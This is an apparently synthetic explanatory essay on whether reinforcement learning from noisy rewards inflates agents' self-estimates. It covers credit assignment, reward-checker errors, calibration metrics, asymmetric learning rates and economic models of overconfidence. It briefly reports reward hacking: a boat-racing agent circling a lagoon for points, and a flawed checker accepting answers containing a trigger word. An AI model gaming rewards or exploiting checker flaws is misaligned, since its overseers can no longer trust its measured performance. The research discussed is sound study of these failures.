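# Can reinforcement learning in noisy environments produce agents with inflated self-models?

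## What an inflated self-model is and how noisy rewards might produce one

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and shifts its behaviour toward whatever earned more. Part of that reward can depend on things the agent did not cause, such as the cards it drew or the strength of a teammate. An agent's self-model is whatever in it encodes how well it will do or how much its actions affect outcomes. The self-model is inflated when it overestimates the agent's success rate or its influence on outcomes. The question is whether learning from rewards that depend partly on luck tends to produce agents with inflated self-models.

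Suppose an agent plays ten games and wins six. A coin flip decides half the games, and skill decides the rest. The agent wins the skill games with some unknown probability s, so its overall chance of winning a game is 0.25 + 0.5s. A win rate of 0.6 therefore corresponds to s = 0.7, not 0.6. But ten games are few, and an agent with s = 0.5, no better than its opponents, would win six or more of them 38 percent of the time. If every value of s was equally plausible beforehand, Bayes' rule gives an expected skill of about 0.62 and a 30 percent chance that the agent is weaker than its opponents. Any one agent in this position may guess too high or too low, so inflation is interesting only if such agents overestimate their skill on average.

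### Policies, values and credit

An agent's policy is the rule that turns situations into actions. The value of a situation is the total reward the agent can expect from then on if it follows its policy, with later rewards usually counting for less. In *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023) call this value v and use q for the value of taking a particular action first and then following the policy. The action's advantage is q − v, which measures how much better the action is than the policy's average in the same situation.

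Suppose a good opening move raises the chance of winning from 0.50 to 0.55. With a reward of 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, the move's advantage is 0.05. The agent observes only a 1 or a 0, so it has to detect this small, steady difference among large random ones. Working out how much each action contributed to a later reward is called the credit assignment problem, and it is hard in large part because feedback is noisy and delayed.

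*Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Mesnard, Weber and colleagues, 2021) describes the problem as separating skill from luck. In its example, a child named Alice plays soccer badly, but her team wins because her teammate Megan is very good. A standard policy gradient method makes actions more or less likely in proportion to the reward that followed them, so it reinforces everything Alice did. Subtracting a baseline, normally the value expected beforehand, does not fix this. Alice didn't know how good Megan was, so the baseline was an even chance of winning, and the win still counts as better than expected.

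### Luck in the outcome and errors in the record

Alice did win, but her win is unreliable evidence of how well she played. This is an example of outcome noise, which is variation in reward that the agent's actions do not cause. Outcome noise differs from recording error, where the scorer rewards an agent that failed or doesn't reward one that succeeded.

In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) distinguish noisy rewards, which most reinforcement learning methods allow for, from corrupt rewards, which need not be unbiased estimates of the true reward. They cite an agent in a boat-racing game that earned a high score by circling a lagoon and hitting the same targets, but lost every race. More laps would not have corrected the mistake, because the score itself was a biased measure of racing well.

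Recording errors are a current problem in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a method for training language models in which a program checks each answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of what happens when the checker makes mistakes. If the checker rewards wrong answers at rate a and fails to reward correct ones at rate b, regardless of anything else about the answer, a model that is right with probability p is rewarded with probability a + (1 − a − b)p. When a is 0.1 and b is 0.2, a model that is right 10 percent of the time is rewarded 17 percent of the time, and one that is right 80 percent of the time is rewarded 66 percent of the time. So even if recording errors are purely random, an agent whose self-model is an average of recorded rewards will overestimate its ability if it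 is weak and underestimate it if it is strong.

The noise harms the policy less than the self-model here, because comparing answers with one another cancels the constant a and leaves a weaker signal in the right direction. Gupta and Joshi conclude that random errors mostly slow learning, whereas errors that the model can learn to trigger may ruin it. In one experiment they review, training with a checker that wrongly accepted answers with a "python" trigger left accuracy at 0.6 percent, compared with 85.6 percent with a clean checker.

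### Where a self-model could sit

A value function is the most literal candidate for a self-model, since it continually forecasts the agent's own reward. A language model can also develop something like a value function without anyone building it in. In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) generated 300 conversations in which a model guesses a hidden rule and receives +1 or −1. They compared the internal activity of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, just before and just after the text satisfied the rule. The difference gave a direction in that activity that tracks whether things are going well. When they pushed the activity along this direction, Qwen more often said that its answers to competition mathematics problems would be correct, and it backtracked less.

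The researchers also trained copies of the model to prefer an arbitrary word. The preferred word became the highest-valued option in 36 percent of trials, up from 21 percent. When told to use that word in their variable names, the copies also wrote code with fewer comments, much as the original model did when the researchers pushed its value direction up. The training signal was consistent, so noise didn't cause the effect. But the result suggests that training a model toward one thing can raise an internal estimate of success at something unrelated.

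An agent can also hold an explicit belief about its ability, like the 0.62 in the opening case. Language-model agents have few such beliefs so far. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026) describes a self-model as covering capabilities, knowledge boundaries and uncertainty, and calls it fragmentary in current systems.

One can also ask a model directly how likely it is to succeed. *LLMs Can Predict Failure Risk* (2026) asks a model for its chance of solving a mathematics problem in a single attempt, as a whole number from 0 to 100, and tells it not to start on the solution. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes this estimate from the model's confidence in an answer it has already produced. What the model states may also differ from what its network encodes. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers on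 the model's internal activity before it began writing its answer. These classifiers generally predicted success on mathematics and coding tasks better than the length or wording of the question did. This suggests that the network encodes information about its chance of success, but not that the model uses it.

A policy on its own may contain no self-model. For example, a table that pairs each position with a move holds no forecast of winning. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved a related result about models of the environment in *General agents contain world models*. An agent that reliably achieves many multi-step goals must encode an accurate model of how its environment responds to actions, whereas the policy of an agent that is optimal only for immediate goals need not reveal anything about this. Their proof gives the agent a choice between two goals and uses the fact that a competent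 agent pursues the more achievable one. The agent's choices are therefore nearly a ranking of its own chances of success, though the ranking can be read only from its behaviour. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that randomise, although the model that can be extracted from them is less accurate.

### Competence, control and certainty

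*The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) separates three things that research on humans had long called overconfidence. A student who thinks he got five of ten quiz questions right when he got three shows overestimation. Overplacement is ranking oneself too high against others, as when a student thinks she came top but half the class beat her. Overprecision is being too sure that one's beliefs are accurate. When researchers ask people for ranges that should contain the truth 90 percent of the time, the ranges contain it less than half the time. Overplacement requires other agents to compare with, so it matters little for an agent that trains alone.

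Overestimation here covers both ability and control, which are worth separating for learning agents. Suppose a slot machine has two levers, each of which pays out 80 percent of the time. An agent that values the game at 0.8 is correct. But if it also behaves as though its choice of lever explained its winnings, it overrates its control, since the advantage of either lever is zero. Testing the value estimate would not reveal this error. Moore and Healy report that people are most likely to overrate their control where it is low, and tend to underrate it where it is high. Rough guesses that lean toward the middle would explain the underrating, but vanity would not.

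Overprecision, or excessive certainty, is harder to separate from overestimation. In most studies of overestimation, participants give the probability that a single answer is right, and someone who is too sure of that answer is both overestimating their performance and being overprecise. The same is true of a language model that gives too high a probability for one of its answers.

### Measuring inflation

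A forecaster is calibrated if events it gives a probability of 0.8 happen 80 percent of the time. Suppose an agent attempts ten tasks and again succeeds at six. It had given itself a 0.9 chance of success on five of them, and it succeeded at four. It had given itself a 0.6 chance on the other five, and it succeeded at two.

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between stated probability and success rate across bins of forecasts, weighted by bin size. The gaps here are 0.1 and 0.2, so the ECE is 0.15. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the result, with success counting as 1 and failure as 0. Lower is better, and the score here is 0.225. AUROC, a measure of discrimination, is the chance that a random success had a higher stated probability than a random failure, with ties counting half. Of the 24 success-failure pairs, 12 are in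 the right order, 10 tie and 2 are reversed, so the AUROC is 17/24, or 0.71.

Other forecasts for the same ten results show what each number misses:

| Stated for the two groups | Mean stated minus success rate | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.6 | +0.15 | 0.15 | 0.225 | 0.71 |
| 0.7 and 0.2 | −0.15 | 0.15 | 0.225 | 0.71 |
| 0.8 and 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.200 | 0.71 |
| 0.6 for all ten | 0 | 0 | 0.240 | 0.50 |

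The boastful agent in the first row and the modest one in the second get identical scores on all three standard measures. Only the signed gap distinguishes them, so a high ECE alone is not evidence of inflation. The agent in the last row is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell its successes from its failures.

Discrimination can also get worse as performance improves. Lugoloobi and colleagues found that more reasoning effort raised the open model GPT-OSS-20B's success on mathematics from 86.6 to 92.0 percent but lowered the AUROC of their linear classifier from 0.78 to 0.64. A nonlinear classifier still reached 0.76.

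Small samples also distort these figures. A perfectly calibrated agent that states a 0.8 chance of success on each of five tasks will succeed at exactly four only 41 percent of the time, so its measured ECE will usually be above zero by chance.

### Why noise should average out

The simplest learning rule moves a value estimate V a fixed fraction α of the way toward each new reward r, so that V becomes V + α(r − V). The average move is zero when V equals the average reward and downward when V is higher. If rewards of 0 and 1 are equally likely and α = 0.1, V ends up scattered around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.11. Noisier rewards would widen the scatter without shifting its centre. An agent that averages its whole history eventually gets closer, with a typical error of 0.16 after ten games and 0.016 after a thousand.

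The same is true of policies. Mesnard and colleagues describe the standard policy gradient as unbiased but high in variance. Alice will also play well in games that her team loses, and over enough games the undeserved credit and the undeserved blame cancel. *The Credit Assignment Problem*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, compares this to a firm that gives its chief executive a share of the profits without knowing whether the money was deserved. The essay adds that the agent has to get into the same situation over and over again. An agent that meets a situation only three times can't rely on the errors cancelling.

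Noise can also make an ideal reasoner misjudge its own performance. In Moore and Healy's model, a quiz-taker who expected to score five, and has only a vague sense of how it went, estimates a score between five and what that vague sense suggests. If the quiz was hard and she really scored two, she will on average overestimate her score, even though her reasoning is sound. These errors also cancel out across quizzes if they turn out easier than expected as often as harder. But an agent that starts with too high an opinion of itself will correct it more slowly when its feedback is noisy, so early tests will find inflation that was there from the start and that the noise has preserved.

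The default expectation, then, is that noise alone makes self-models less accurate, with errors as likely to fall below the truth as above it.

### Ways the averaging could fail

The average is accurate only if good and bad surprises move the estimate equally. A learner that updates more after successes than after failures settles on an estimate that is too high. This requires noise, because without surprises the learner has nothing to weigh unevenly.

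Ability and environment may also be impossible to tell apart. Suppose the agent in the opening case doesn't know how much of the game is chance. A long-run win rate of 0.6 fits a skill of 0.6 if no games are coin flips, 0.7 if half are, and a perfect 1.0 if four-fifths are. Playing more games makes the agent's estimate of its win rate more precise but doesn't separate skill from chance, so its initial assumptions can persist however much data it collects. The economists Hestermann and Le Yaouanq analyse people with this problem. Those who begin overconfident take too much credit for success and blame outside factors too much for failure, but their dissatisfaction also drives them to try new environments, where they may revise their view of themselves.

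Selection can also inflate an agent's expectations. Suppose an agent plays ten slot machines ten times each, and every machine pays out half the time. Each estimate of a machine's payout rate is unbiased, but the highest of the ten will average about 0.74. If the agent picks that machine and trusts the estimate, it will expect to win about 74% of the time but win only half the time on average. Noise directly causes this error, because with steady payoffs the ten estimates would be the same and picking the highest would not inflate the agent's expectations.

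The training algorithm may also be skewed. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common method for RLVR, scores each sampled answer against others to the same prompt. Gupta and Joshi note that its advantage estimates are too low on hard prompts and too high on easy ones.

Finally, the reward may ignore confidence. An RLVR checker gives a reward of 1 for a correct final answer whether the model's stated confidence was near certainty or no better than a guess, so the reward does nothing to correct an exaggerated probability. Stated confidence could therefore inflate even without noise. If a model's confidence rises during training on noisy rewards, the experimenter needs an otherwise identical run without the noise to tell whether the noise caused the rise.

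## Models of learners that credit themselves too much for success

Random rewards average out only if a learner gives good and bad surprises equal weight, and people often don't. They tend to credit successes to their own ability and blame failures on chance or circumstances, which psychologists call self-attribution bias. Economists and neuroscientists have built versions of this bias into formal models of learning. These models can be used to calculate how much a given bias inflates a learner's estimate of its own ability, and how that inflation changes with the amount of noise.

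### Larger steps after good surprises

The simplest version gives the value-learning rule two step sizes. After a reward r, the estimate V moves by a₊(r − V) if the reward was better than expected and by a₋(r − V) if it was worse. Suppose the reward is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. A win raises V by a₊(1 − V) and a loss lowers it by a₋V, so the average change per game is

p·a₊(1 − V) − (1 − p)·a₋V.

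The estimate comes to rest where this average is zero:

V = a₊p / (a₊p + a₋(1 − p)).

If the agent wins half its games and the step sizes are 0.3 for wins and 0.1 for losses, V settles at 0.75. There, a win raises the estimate by 0.3 × 0.25 and a loss lowers it by 0.1 × 0.75, both of which equal 0.075. An agent that tallied its results but counted every win three times would get the same estimate. The rule multiplies the true odds of winning by a₊/a₋, which is 3 here.

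| True chance of winning | Resting estimate when a₊/a₋ = 3 | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.96 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

The bias disappears at both ends of the table, where nothing is left to chance.

More experience does not help, because V keeps jittering around 0.75 if the step sizes are fixed and settles on exactly 0.75 if they shrink as experience accumulates. In *Disappointment Aversion and Expectiles*, Bellini, Maccheroni and colleagues (2025) prove that with shrinking steps the estimate converges for any bounded reward whose distribution stays the same across trials. The steps must shrink slowly enough that their sum is infinite but fast enough that the sum of their squares is finite. The estimate converges to what statisticians call an expectile, the point where the average amount by which rewards exceed it, multiplied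 by a₊, equals the average amount by which they fall short of it, multiplied by a₋. When a₊ and a₋ are equal, the expectile is the mean.

Adding a constant to every reward adds the same constant to the expectile, and multiplying every reward by a positive number multiplies the expectile by that number. Inflation therefore grows in proportion to the noise. For example, if an agent with step sizes in the ratio 3 to 1 receives a reward of 9 or 11 with equal probability, its estimate settles at 10.5, which is 0.5 above the mean. If the reward is instead 5 or 15, the noise is five times as large and the estimate settles at 12.5, which is 2.5 above the same mean.

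The same mathematics can also produce learners that underestimate themselves. Bellini and colleagues focus mainly on disappointment aversion, where bad surprises count for more than good ones and the estimate settles below the mean. The ratio of the step sizes determines whether the estimate is too high or too low, and how far off it is depends on the noise.

A related rule inflates the agent's sense of control as well as its estimate of V. Suppose an agent plays the slot machine with two levers that each pay out 80 percent of the time, and sees what both levers would have paid on every round. Lefebvre, Summerfield and Bogacz (2022), in *A Normative Account of Confirmation Bias During Reinforcement Learning*, study agents that take larger steps after any result that favours their choice, either a win on the lever they pulled or a loss on the other one. If the ratio of step sizes is 3 and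 the agent sticks with the lever it values more, their equations give estimated values of 0.92 for the chosen lever and 0.57 for the other. The agent overestimates its winnings by 0.12 per round and acts as if its choice of lever were worth 0.35 per round, even though both levers pay out equally often. A review of such learning rates, *The computational roots of positivity and confirmation biases in reinforcement learning*, likewise concludes that the asymmetry makes learners too optimistic about having chosen well.

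### When lopsided learning earns more reward

In simulations, an agent that misjudges its odds often earns more reward than one that judges them accurately, because it only has to rank its options correctly to choose well.

Lefebvre and colleagues simulated agents that chose between two options for 1,024 rounds and saw both results each time. When the agents always took the option with the higher estimate, those that averaged past rewards did best, by about 0.2 percent. When the choices were partly random, the biased agents earned 1.6, 4.6 and 5.5 percent more at three increasing levels of randomness. This randomness is separate from noise in the outcomes.

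The advantage arises because biased learning widens the gap between the two estimates. The agents used a softmax rule, in which the chance of taking the better-valued option depends on the gap divided by a "temperature" that sets how random the choices are. At a temperature of 0.3, an agent takes the better option 73 percent of the time when the gap is 0.3 and 88 percent of the time when it is 0.6. In one example, the better option paid out 65 percent of the time, and biased agents came to value it at about 0.8.

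If early luck favours the worse option, a strongly biased agent keeps finding confirmation for it and may never switch. For an agent that always takes its favourite, Lefebvre and colleagues derive the ratio of step sizes above which this can happen. To calculate it, divide the better option's payout odds by the worse option's and take the square root. The critical ratio is 1.86 for payout rates of 0.65 and 0.35, but only 1.22 for 0.55 and 0.45, so a smaller bias can trap the agent when the options are hard to tell apart.

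Pessimism can also widen the gap between the learned values of two options. Cazé and van der Meer (2010), in *Adaptive properties of differential learning rates for positive and negative outcomes*, compared agents that learned more from gains, more from losses, or equally from both. The gain learner did best when the two options paid out with probability 0.1 and 0.2, but the loss learner, which underestimates rewards, did best at 0.8 and 0.9. The resting-value formula explains why. Learning three times as fast from gains as from losses turns 0.1 and 0.2 into 0.25 and 0.43, which are easier to tell apart, but it pushes 0.8 and 0.9 closer together, to 0.92 and 0.96. The opposite ratio turns 0.8 and 0.9 into 0.57 and 0.75.

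In *Evolving choice hysteresis in reinforcement learning*, Hoxha, Sperber and Palminteri (2024) let simulated evolution choose the step sizes. Each population had 1,000 agents, which saw only the results of the options they picked. After 160 trials, the 5 percent that had chosen the better option least often dropped out, and the top 5 percent left two copies of themselves. The researchers ran this for 200 generations and repeated the simulation 100 times for each task.

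In six of the seven tasks with fixed payout rates, every repetition ended with larger steps after good surprises. The exception was a rich task with payout rates of 45 and 95 percent, where only 36 percent of repetitions ended that way. None did when the options swapped payout rates 31 times during the 160 trials. A loss is then a useful sign that the options have swapped, and an agent that learns little from losses misses it. Hoxha and colleagues describe the benefit in stable tasks as noise cancellation, because the widened gap stops an unlucky run from making the agent abandon the better option.

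Whether the bias helps also depends on group size. Bergerot, Barfuss and Romanczuk (2024), in *Moderate confirmation bias enhances decision-making in groups of reinforcement-learning agents*, simulated agents that could see one another's choices and rewards. With payout rates of 90 and 70 percent, a lone biased agent earned less than an unbiased one. Groups of biased agents earned more than unbiased groups once they were large enough, and stronger bias required a larger group. At a bias ratio of 9, the threshold was between four and six agents.

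These simulations give a reason why a lopsided learning rule might evolve, or why a designer might pick one. They are weaker evidence that an inflated self-model is useful in itself. Hoxha and colleagues scored agents on how often they chose the better option, so a false estimate did not lower an agent's score as long as the agent still ranked the options correctly. An agent that had to decide how much to bet on its own success, or whether to ask for help, would do worse because of the error.

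### Taking too much credit inside Bayes' rule

Step sizes don't represent why an agent won. In *Learning to Be Overconfident* (2001), the economists Simon Gervais and Terrance Odean model a learner with an explicit belief about its own ability. The learner is a trader who receives a tip each period and finds out at the end of the period whether it was genuine or worthless. A high-ability trader gets a genuine tip with probability H, and a low-ability trader gets one with the smaller probability L. The trader knows both probabilities but not its own ability.

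Say the trader starts with probability φ of being high-ability and has s successes in t periods. Under Bayes' rule, the odds of being high-ability are

φ/(1 − φ) × (H/L)^s × ((1 − H)/(1 − L))^(t − s).

Each success multiplies the odds by H/L, which is above 1, and each failure multiplies them by (1 − H)/(1 − L), which is below 1. Gervais and Odean's biased trader updates correctly after a failure but multiplies the odds by γH/L after a success, where γ is greater than 1. If γ is 2, each success multiplies the odds by twice the correct factor.

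If L = 0.3 and H = 0.6, a trader who succeeds 3 times in 10 has exactly the average record of a low-ability trader. An unbiased trader who starts with even odds of being high-ability and gets this record ends up with a 0.14 probability of being high-ability. With γ = 2, the three successes multiply the odds by an extra 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, which raises the probability to 0.56, so the biased trader concludes that it probably has high ability.

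Gervais and Odean find that expected overconfidence first rises and then, if the bias is not too strong, falls. Suppose half of all traders are high-ability, so that traders' average belief that they are high-ability should be 0.50. Unbiased traders' average belief stays at 0.50 over time, although individual traders are often wrong. With a bias of γ = 1.5, the average belief is 0.54 after one period, 0.66 after ten, 0.61 after a hundred and 0.50 after a thousand. Early on, traders have had enough successes to credit themselves too much but too few failures to correct this. Overconfidence is therefore greatest among traders who are fairly new and have recently done well.

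A strong enough bias prevents the correction altogether. An unbiased trader with these values of L and H becomes more confident over time if it succeeds in more than 45 percent of periods. With γ = 1.5 the bar drops to 34 percent, which a low-ability trader's 30 percent still fails to clear. With γ = 2 the bar is 29 percent, and the low-ability trader passes. The tipping point is the γ that puts the bar exactly at L:

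γ* = (L/H) × ((1 − L)/(1 − H))^((1 − L)/L).

For L = 0.3 and H = 0.6, this threshold is about 1.85. If γ is above it, a low-ability trader eventually becomes certain that its ability is high, but this can take a long time. With γ = 2, after a thousand periods, about a fifth of low-ability traders would still think their ability is more likely to be low than high.

The threshold falls sharply when outcomes are weak evidence of ability. For L = 0.5 and H = 0.55 it is about 1.01, so over-crediting each success by a little more than 1 percent is enough. The two types produce almost the same records, so each period provides very little unbiased evidence, and even a small consistent bias outweighs it.

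Outcome noise has this effect directly. Suppose coin flips replace half of the periods in the first example, as in the game that opened the previous section. The two success rates move from 0.3 and 0.6 to 0.40 and 0.55, and γ* drops from 1.85 to 1.12. If coin flips decide nine-tenths of the periods, γ* drops to 1.004. At the other extreme, if a high-ability trader never failed, a single failure would prove low ability whatever the value of γ. In this model, noise weakens the evidence that would otherwise correct for the trader's extra credit, without changing how much extra credit the trader takes.

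The certainty depends on the trader considering only two possible abilities. A trader that has succeeded in 30 percent of a thousand periods but is convinced that it succeeds 60 percent of the time should suspect that something is wrong with its reasoning, but Gervais and Odean's trader never checks. A learner that allowed for any ability from 0 to 1 and counted each success twice would settle on 0.46 instead of 0.6. This error is smaller, but it occurs at any bias above 1, and more data doesn't remove it.

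### When beliefs and explanations feed each other

Gervais and Odean's trader takes the same extra credit for every success, regardless of how able it currently believes it is. A real learner's explanations for its results may depend on its self-image. A student who believes she is good at mathematics may blame a bad mark on an unfair test, while a student who doubts her ability takes it as confirmation. Zamfir and Dayan (2022), in *Interactions between attributions and beliefs at trial-by-trial level*, built a simulated agent whose self-image and explanations influence each other, and found the same pattern in people playing a maze game.

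The agent holds a skill belief s, which can be any number. The logistic function σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)) converts it into an expected chance of winning, so s = 0 corresponds to 50 percent and s = 1 to 73 percent. After each game the agent attributes the result either to itself or to something external. The probability that it attributes the result to itself is

- σ(β_w(s − x_w)) after a win, and
- 1 − σ(β_l(s − x_l)) after a loss.

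A higher skill belief therefore makes the agent more likely to take credit for wins and less likely to take the blame for losses. The slopes β_w and β_l set how strongly belief affects the explanation, and x_w and x_l are the beliefs at which the two explanations are equally likely. The agent then updates its belief:

s becomes s + α(o − σ(s)),

where o is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The learning rate α is larger when the agent has attributed the result to itself.

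Zamfir and Dayan ran this agent many times with each of two main settings. Every run started at s = 0 and used the same sequence of results, drawn with wins and losses equally likely.

| | Weak loop | Strong loop |
|---|---|---|
| Slope for wins, β_w | 2 | 100 |
| Slope for losses, β_l | 2 | 1 |
| Midpoint for wins, x_w | 0 | −0.03 |
| Midpoint for losses, x_l | 0 | 0 |
| α when the agent attributes the result to itself | 0.10 | 0.15 |
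| α when it attributes the result to something external | 0.05 | 0 |
| Number of runs | 100 | 300 |

The skill beliefs diverged between runs even though every run had the same wins and losses in the same order. The runs differed only because the agent draws each explanation at random, with the probabilities above. One copy can therefore credit a win to its own skill while another attributes the same win to circumstances, and the two then learn different amounts from it.

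With the weak loop, each random difference between copies fades. Copies that happened to take credit for more of their first five wins held higher beliefs for a while, but the difference was gone by trial 90. The spread still kept growing, because new random differences kept arriving and the loop slowed their decay. For example, a copy that has drifted up to s = 1 expects to win 73 percent of its games while winning half. According to the equations, its average correction would be 0.017 per game if its attributions ignored its belief. With the loop, it learns more from wins than from losses, so the correction is only 0.008. When Zamfir and Dayan made attributions independent of belief but kept their average frequency the same, the runs spread out less, which confirmed the loop's role.

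This setting treats wins and losses symmetrically, so a copy that drifts down has as much trouble getting back up as one that drifts up has coming back down. The loop spreads beliefs out without raising their average. It can turn a lucky explanation into a lasting overestimate, but it can produce lasting underestimates just as easily.

The strong loop behaves differently. With a slope of 100, a small change in the agent's belief, s, can sharply change how often it credits itself for a win. At s = 0 it does so 95 percent of the time. If the first game is a loss, half the copies blame themselves, and their belief falls to −0.075. The other half blame something external and learn nothing, so their belief stays at 0. If the next game is a win, the copies that stayed at 0 will almost certainly take the credit, but the copies that blamed themselves will do so only about 1 percent of the time. Because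 copies don't learn from results they attribute to something external, the ones that blamed themselves have nearly stopped learning from success.

From there the two groups move further apart. Below the switch, the agent ignores wins and still learns from some losses, so its belief falls. Above it, the agent learns from every win but only from some losses, and it counts fewer losses as its belief rises. For an agent that wins half its games, the average change above the switch is 0.075 × (1 − σ(s))², which is always positive. The belief therefore has no resting point and keeps climbing, more and more slowly, toward an expectation of winning every game. Two copies with the same skill and the same record can thus move toward opposite extremes.

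A third simulation suggests that such differences can go unnoticed when results are balanced. Zamfir and Dayan compared the weak-loop agent with a "vulnerable" one that was quicker to blame itself for losses when its skill belief was low and learned more from results it attributed to itself. The two kinds of agent looked much alike while wins and losses were balanced, but a final streak of 25 losses lowered the vulnerable agents' skill beliefs much further. The researchers intended this as a simplified model of depression, so it concerns deflated self-beliefs rather than inflated ones. Still, it implies that testing an agent's self-model on an ordinary mix of results may not reveal how the agent would respond to an unusual run.

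The agent in these simulations has no separate estimate of how much of the game is luck, which limits what the simulations can show about control. Its single number s represents both its skill and its chance of winning. An agent that represented the two separately could reason about which results were informative, instead of drawing its explanations from a fixed formula.

### Where the bias comes from

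All these models assume that the learner starts out favouring its successes, and none explains why it would. If the two step sizes are equal, or γ is set to 1, the average inflation disappears at any level of noise. Noise makes the asymmetric learner's error larger, deprives the biased trader of the evidence that would correct it, and creates the random differences that the loop in Zamfir and Dayan's agent then sustains.

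The evolutionary simulations show that an outer process that rewards good choices can produce a lopsided learning rule that nobody designed. Something similar may happen in language models. *In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters* (2024) had a language model choose repeatedly between slot machines, with the results so far in its prompt, and fitted the two-step-size rule to its choices. The best fit had a step size of 0.87 after good surprises and 0.10 after bad ones. At a payout rate of 50 percent, an agent with those step sizes would settle on an estimate of 0.90.

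Nobody had built that asymmetry into the model. But the researchers inferred the step sizes from the model's choices, and as Hoxha and colleagues point out, a habit of repeating earlier choices can produce a similar pattern. The researchers also can't determine from the fit whether the asymmetry came from training on noisy rewards or from human text, in which people often explain their wins and losses.

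## Models of Bayesian learners that still misjudge their ability

A learner that follows Bayes' rule gives no extra weight to its successes. Like Gervais and Odean's unbiased traders, such learners judge their ability correctly on average, however noisy their results, as long as their starting beliefs match the abilities in the population. Individual learners can still be wrong. Economists have found several ways for Bayesian learners to misjudge themselves, usually because they don't know how much of their success comes from things other than ability.

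### Telling ability apart from the environment

In a model by Hestermann and Le Yaouanq (2019), in *It's not my Fault! Self-Confidence and Experimentation*, an agent's chance of success depends on its own ability and on the quality of its environment. Both are fixed, and the agent has to learn about both from its successes and failures. In the simplest version each is either high or low. Suppose the chances of winning a game are:

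| | Poor environment | Good environment |
|---|---|---|
| Low ability | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| High ability | 0.5 | 0.7 |

An agent with low ability plays in a good environment and wins half its games. It started out 80 percent sure that its ability was high and thought good and poor environments equally likely. After enough games, its win rate rules out low ability in a poor environment, which predicts a win rate of 0.3, and high ability in a good environment, which predicts 0.7. The remaining explanations are high ability in a poor environment, which started with a weight of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, and low ability in a good environment, which started with 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. Both predict a win rate of 0.5, so more games can't distinguish them, and the agent stays 80 percent sure that its ability is high. An otherwise identical agent that started out 20 percent sure would stay at 20 percent.

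Both agents correctly expect to win half their games, so testing their forecasts in this environment would reveal no error. The error appears in a new environment picked at random, where the confident agent expects to win 56 percent of its games but will win 40 percent on average.

Outcome noise slows learning when the two explanations predict nearly the same win rate, but it causes neither the initial error nor the tie between them. If high ability in a poor environment gave a win rate of 0.45 instead of 0.5, the agent could eventually tell the difference, but it would need roughly 550 games to go from 80 percent sure of high ability to 80 percent sure of low ability.

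A Bayesian agent that starts out overconfident can also appear to have a self-attribution bias. Hestermann and Le Yaouanq describe a manager working with an employee whose skill is unknown. If a project nearly always fails unless both are skilled, a manager who is sure of his own skill blames the employee for a failure, while a manager who thinks he is unskilled learns almost nothing about the employee. If one skilled person is enough, the confident manager blames bad luck instead. In both cases, he concludes that his ability made little difference to a failure but a large difference to a success. These conclusions follow from his starting belief by Bayes' rule, so biased explanations alone don't show that someone's reasoning is self-serving.

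Hestermann and Le Yaouanq prove that an agent eventually learns its true ability if its environment is redrawn at regular intervals, whatever it believed at first, provided it ruled out no possibility. In the example, the low-ability agent will sooner or later spend time in a poor environment and win only 30 percent of its games, which a high-ability agent would not do over a long run.

The agent may also choose when to move. The confident agent wins half its games and expects to win 56 percent elsewhere, so it leaves if it cares only about its next game. Each move gives it evidence about its ability, and its confidence falls until a good environment seems worth staying in. It may still overrate itself then, but the error no longer does it any harm. An underconfident agent can get stuck in a poor environment. Suppose it has high ability, is only 20 percent sure of this, and wins half its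 games there. It expects to win 44 percent elsewhere, so it stays, although it could win 70 percent in a good environment. An agent that starts out confident can also get stuck this way after an unlucky run.

The starting belief decides between the two explanations in that case, but Jin (2026), in *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives*, shows that Bayes' rule alone sometimes breaks such ties. Jin's example is a worker whose career has stalled. Either she has no ability, in which case her circumstances make no difference, or she has some ability and her circumstances exactly cancel it. Both explanations fit her results perfectly. But the second needs two quantities to take exact values and the first needs only one, so many more combinations of ability and circumstances come close to fitting in the first way. As evidence accumulates, the odds in favour of the first explanation grow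 roughly with the square root of the number of results. The worker ends up blaming herself, even if circumstances were the real reason. Jin applies the theory to agents that act on a neural network's predictions, since many settings of a network's parameters can produce the same predictions. The example gives no reason to expect inflation in particular, because Bayes' rule favours the simpler explanation whether or not it is flattering.

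### Certainty about ability and worsening beliefs about the world

Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack (2018), in *Unrealistic Expectations and Misguided Learning*, study an agent that, unlike Hestermann and Le Yaouanq's, can't revise its opinion of itself. It is certain that its ability is higher than it really is, but it learns about the rest of the world by Bayes' rule and acts on what it learns.

In their main example, average output is

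a + φ − L(e − φ),

where a is the agent's ability, φ is the state of the world, e is the agent's action, and L is the loss when the action doesn't match φ. Suppose a team leader decides how much work to delegate, and the right amount depends on her teammate's skill, φ. Measure both skills on a scale where their true values are 0, and let each point of mismatch cost 0.8 points of output. The leader is certain that her own skill is 1. She starts with the correct belief about her teammate, and keeps each level of delegation long enough to see its average result before changing it.

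| Leader's belief about her teammate, and level of delegation | Output she expects | Average output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| −0.56 | 0.44 | −0.44 |
| −1.05 | −0.05 | −0.84 |
| −1.49 | −0.49 | −1.19 |
| … | … | … |
| −5 | −4 | −4 |

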